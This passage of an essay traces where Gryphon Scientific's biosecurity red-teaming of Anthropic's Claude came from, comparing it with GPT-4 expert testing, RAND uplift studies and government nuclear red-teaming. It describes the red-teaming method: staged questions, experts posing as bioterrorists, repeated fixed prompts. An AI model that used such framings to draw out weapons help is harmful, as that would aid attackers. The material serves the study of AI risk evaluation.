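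At least a rough comparison was possible in early 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it reported that its testers had put a set of questions to both the model and ordinary search engines, and had finished their research faster with GPT-4. But Gaulkin (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that nobody had rigorously compared the model's speed with that of other methods.

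Anthropic may have wanted to know the current level of danger before measuring uplift. It said its aim was to "evaluate a baseline of risk", and by "baseline" it seems to have meant that level, not a comparison group. If Claude had failed at every stage, an expensive experiment to measure uplift would have been pointless. Gryphon returned to its usual approach within months, helping RAND run a comparison with internet-only teams that summer. The first test had no comparison group, so it was not a copy of the gain-of-function study, but that doesn't mean Gryphon had stopped believing in comparisons.

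### Did Gryphon change its mind about published knowledge?

In the gain-of-function study, Gryphon counted no further information risk from a method once scientists had published it. Under that rule, a model that only repeated published methods would have added no risk, however clearly it explained them. By contrast, the testing of Claude treated accurate, detailed help as a danger even when the underlying facts were in the scientific literature.

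This was mainly a change in the question being asked. NIH had to decide which experiments to fund, and refusing to fund one does not remove an existing method from the literature. When Anthropic decides what Claude should answer, however, a refusal can affect who obtains a method and how quickly. In both cases, it makes sense to count only the harm the decision could prevent.

Suppose a method is scattered across five specialist papers, and 2 in 100 biology students could find the papers and work out how they fit together on their own. With a chatbot, 20 in 100 could. Under the 2016 rule, the chatbot's added risk is zero because all five papers are public, even though 18 more students in every 100 could now work out the method.

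Gryphon's principle also seems to have changed a little. By January 2024, Gryphon had trained the participants in OpenAI's study, who learned that their answers could help an attacker "even if drawn from open-source information". That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 rule and much closer to the objection David Relman had made to it, that new combinations of old information could still be dangerous.

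Gryphon's 2019 paper on the spread of biotechnology is a more likely source for this way of thinking than the gain-of-function study. Jackson and colleagues measured how long after its invention a technique reached people with little training or money, treating publication as the start of the process. A Shawn Jackson, probably the same person, also co-wrote OpenAI's study. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the 2019 paper, so Gryphon's government work may have influenced its AI testing through a less famous project.

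The training for OpenAI's study is another link to government. It covered the US policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse, and the seven kinds of experimental result the policy applied to. It also discussed the trade-off between the benefits of research and its potential for misuse. Gryphon was clearly bringing ideas from federal research policy into its AI work by then, but this study was for a different developer and came nearly a year after the Claude testing began.

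### Other possible sources of the method

Casagrande's time as a weapons inspector may explain the content of the questions better than the gain-of-function study does. Riley Griffin told Bloomberg's podcast that Casagrande's team had pretended to be a bioterrorist and asked what such a person would need to know. An inspector similarly has to work out what a weapons programme would require and which parts are missing. This would account for the questions about weapons and targets, since the gain-of-function study had nothing closely comparable. But Casagrande had left Iraq 20 years earlier, and he didn't mention his time there in his Senate statement. The other specialists on his team could also have suggested those questions.

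Another biodefense contractor would probably have divided the questions into stages too, because analysts had long described a biological attack as a series of technical steps. They also commonly calculated the probabilities of such events. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes how the Department of Homeland Security used a probabilistic method in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which it finished in January 2006, when Gryphon was about a year old.

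Other parts of the method look more like Anthropic's choices. The company had already published research on red-teaming with crowdworkers, people recruited to do small tasks online, so it did not need Gryphon to introduce the idea. It also wanted a method it could repeat in many fields, which made techniques specific to virus laboratories less useful. The secure interface and automated tests served that aim.

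The comparison with earlier versions of the model probably also came from the developers, since only they could provide those versions. Similarly, OpenAI built automatic tests for harmful answers partly to compare versions of GPT-4 during training, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*.

OpenAI had also set an example by bringing in outside experts to test GPT-4. It began recruiting them in August 2022, about six months before Gryphon started work, and eventually used more than 50, including specialists in biological risk. They had access to an early version with few safeguards. Anthropic's arrangement with Gryphon was much the same. OpenAI did not publish its account until March 2023, too late to have prompted the Claude testing, but Anthropic may have heard about the work informally, possibly through the Alignment Research Center. The center tested models from both companies, though there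 is no evidence that it passed anything on.

Anthropic's testing went deeper than OpenAI's. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies AI and conflict, told Gaulkin that she had spent about ten hours testing GPT-4. OpenAI described its experts' work as qualitative. Anthropic's experts spent more than 150 hours on biology alone, and Gryphon wrote fixed questions and repeated them. OpenAI's example could explain why Anthropic wanted outside experts, but not why they worked more systematically.

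Nobody involved has clearly explained where the method came from. The gain-of-function study does not appear in Casagrande's Senate statement, Rush's slides or Anthropic's July 2023 post. Pandora Report's collection of Gryphon papers mentions the study and the AI work in consecutive sentences, but as separate achievements. That page lists Casagrande as the contact, so the firm had an obvious chance to claim a connection.

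OpenAI came closest to an explanation when it released a later model, GPT-4o, and said it had designed its biological questions with Gryphon because of the firm's "expertise working with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting". That describes Gryphon's experience rather than its methods, and it comes from a client other than Anthropic. Anthropic may have chosen Gryphon for the same reason, since it too wanted people with decades of experience.

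### What if Anthropic had used someone else?

Another group of specialists could probably have supplied the scientific knowledge. OpenAI had found experts in biological risk without Gryphon in 2022, and Kevin Esvelt has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Dance. Gryphon's advantage was a whole team used to working together on sensitive projects. Anthropic could have recruited individual academics instead, but it would have had to coordinate their work and make their judgements consistent.

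The choice of experts might still have changed the conclusion. Casagrande told the senators that he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could do, while Kahn told Gaulkin of GPT-4, "I didn't think it was that scary." Their opinions aren't directly comparable, because Kahn had tested a different model and concentrated on military and security topics. But OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers had probably influenced what they looked for and how they interpreted it. Anthropic also relied on experts' judgement, and a second team working separately would have shown how much the findings depended on Gryphon.

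The test would have been much worse without outside experts. Anthropic's own staff could have seen whether Claude answered a dangerous question, but without enough specialist knowledge they could not have told a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Using outsiders also reduces the conflict of interest when a company tests its own model. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, warned Gaulkin that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug". Hiring Gryphon only partly reduced that conflict, because Anthropic was paying it.

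Government scientists could also have tested Claude. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. A similar arrangement for biology would have given officials the findings directly, but it might have taken longer to set up in early 2023. Expertise on dangerous pathogens is also spread across many universities and companies, whereas governments control most nuclear weapons expertise.

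Another biodefense contractor would probably have used a similar basic method, including the stages and the repeated questions. A group that specialised in experiments might have included a comparison group with only internet access from the start. Anthropic later ran such comparisons, and its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small controlled studies alongside work with biodefense experts. A different contractor might therefore have run the comparison a few months earlier, though RAND's experience suggests that a small early experiment would have been inconclusive. The Red Lines are the part that another firm was least likely to propose in the same form, because few contractors had spent as long as Gryphon weighing the benefits of dangerous biology against its risks.

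Gryphon's involvement probably mattered most for how officials received the findings. Casagrande could speak as a scientist, a federal adviser and a former weapons inspector, which few other testers could have done. Bloomberg Law introduced him as a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, and Bloomberg's podcast also stressed the UN job without mentioning the gain-of-function study. Journalists choose such details to interest readers, so these descriptions are only a rough guide to what impressed the White House. Few officials might have read a report with the same results from a less well-known contractor, although Esvelt's part in the demonstration suggests that a determined academic could have got their attention.
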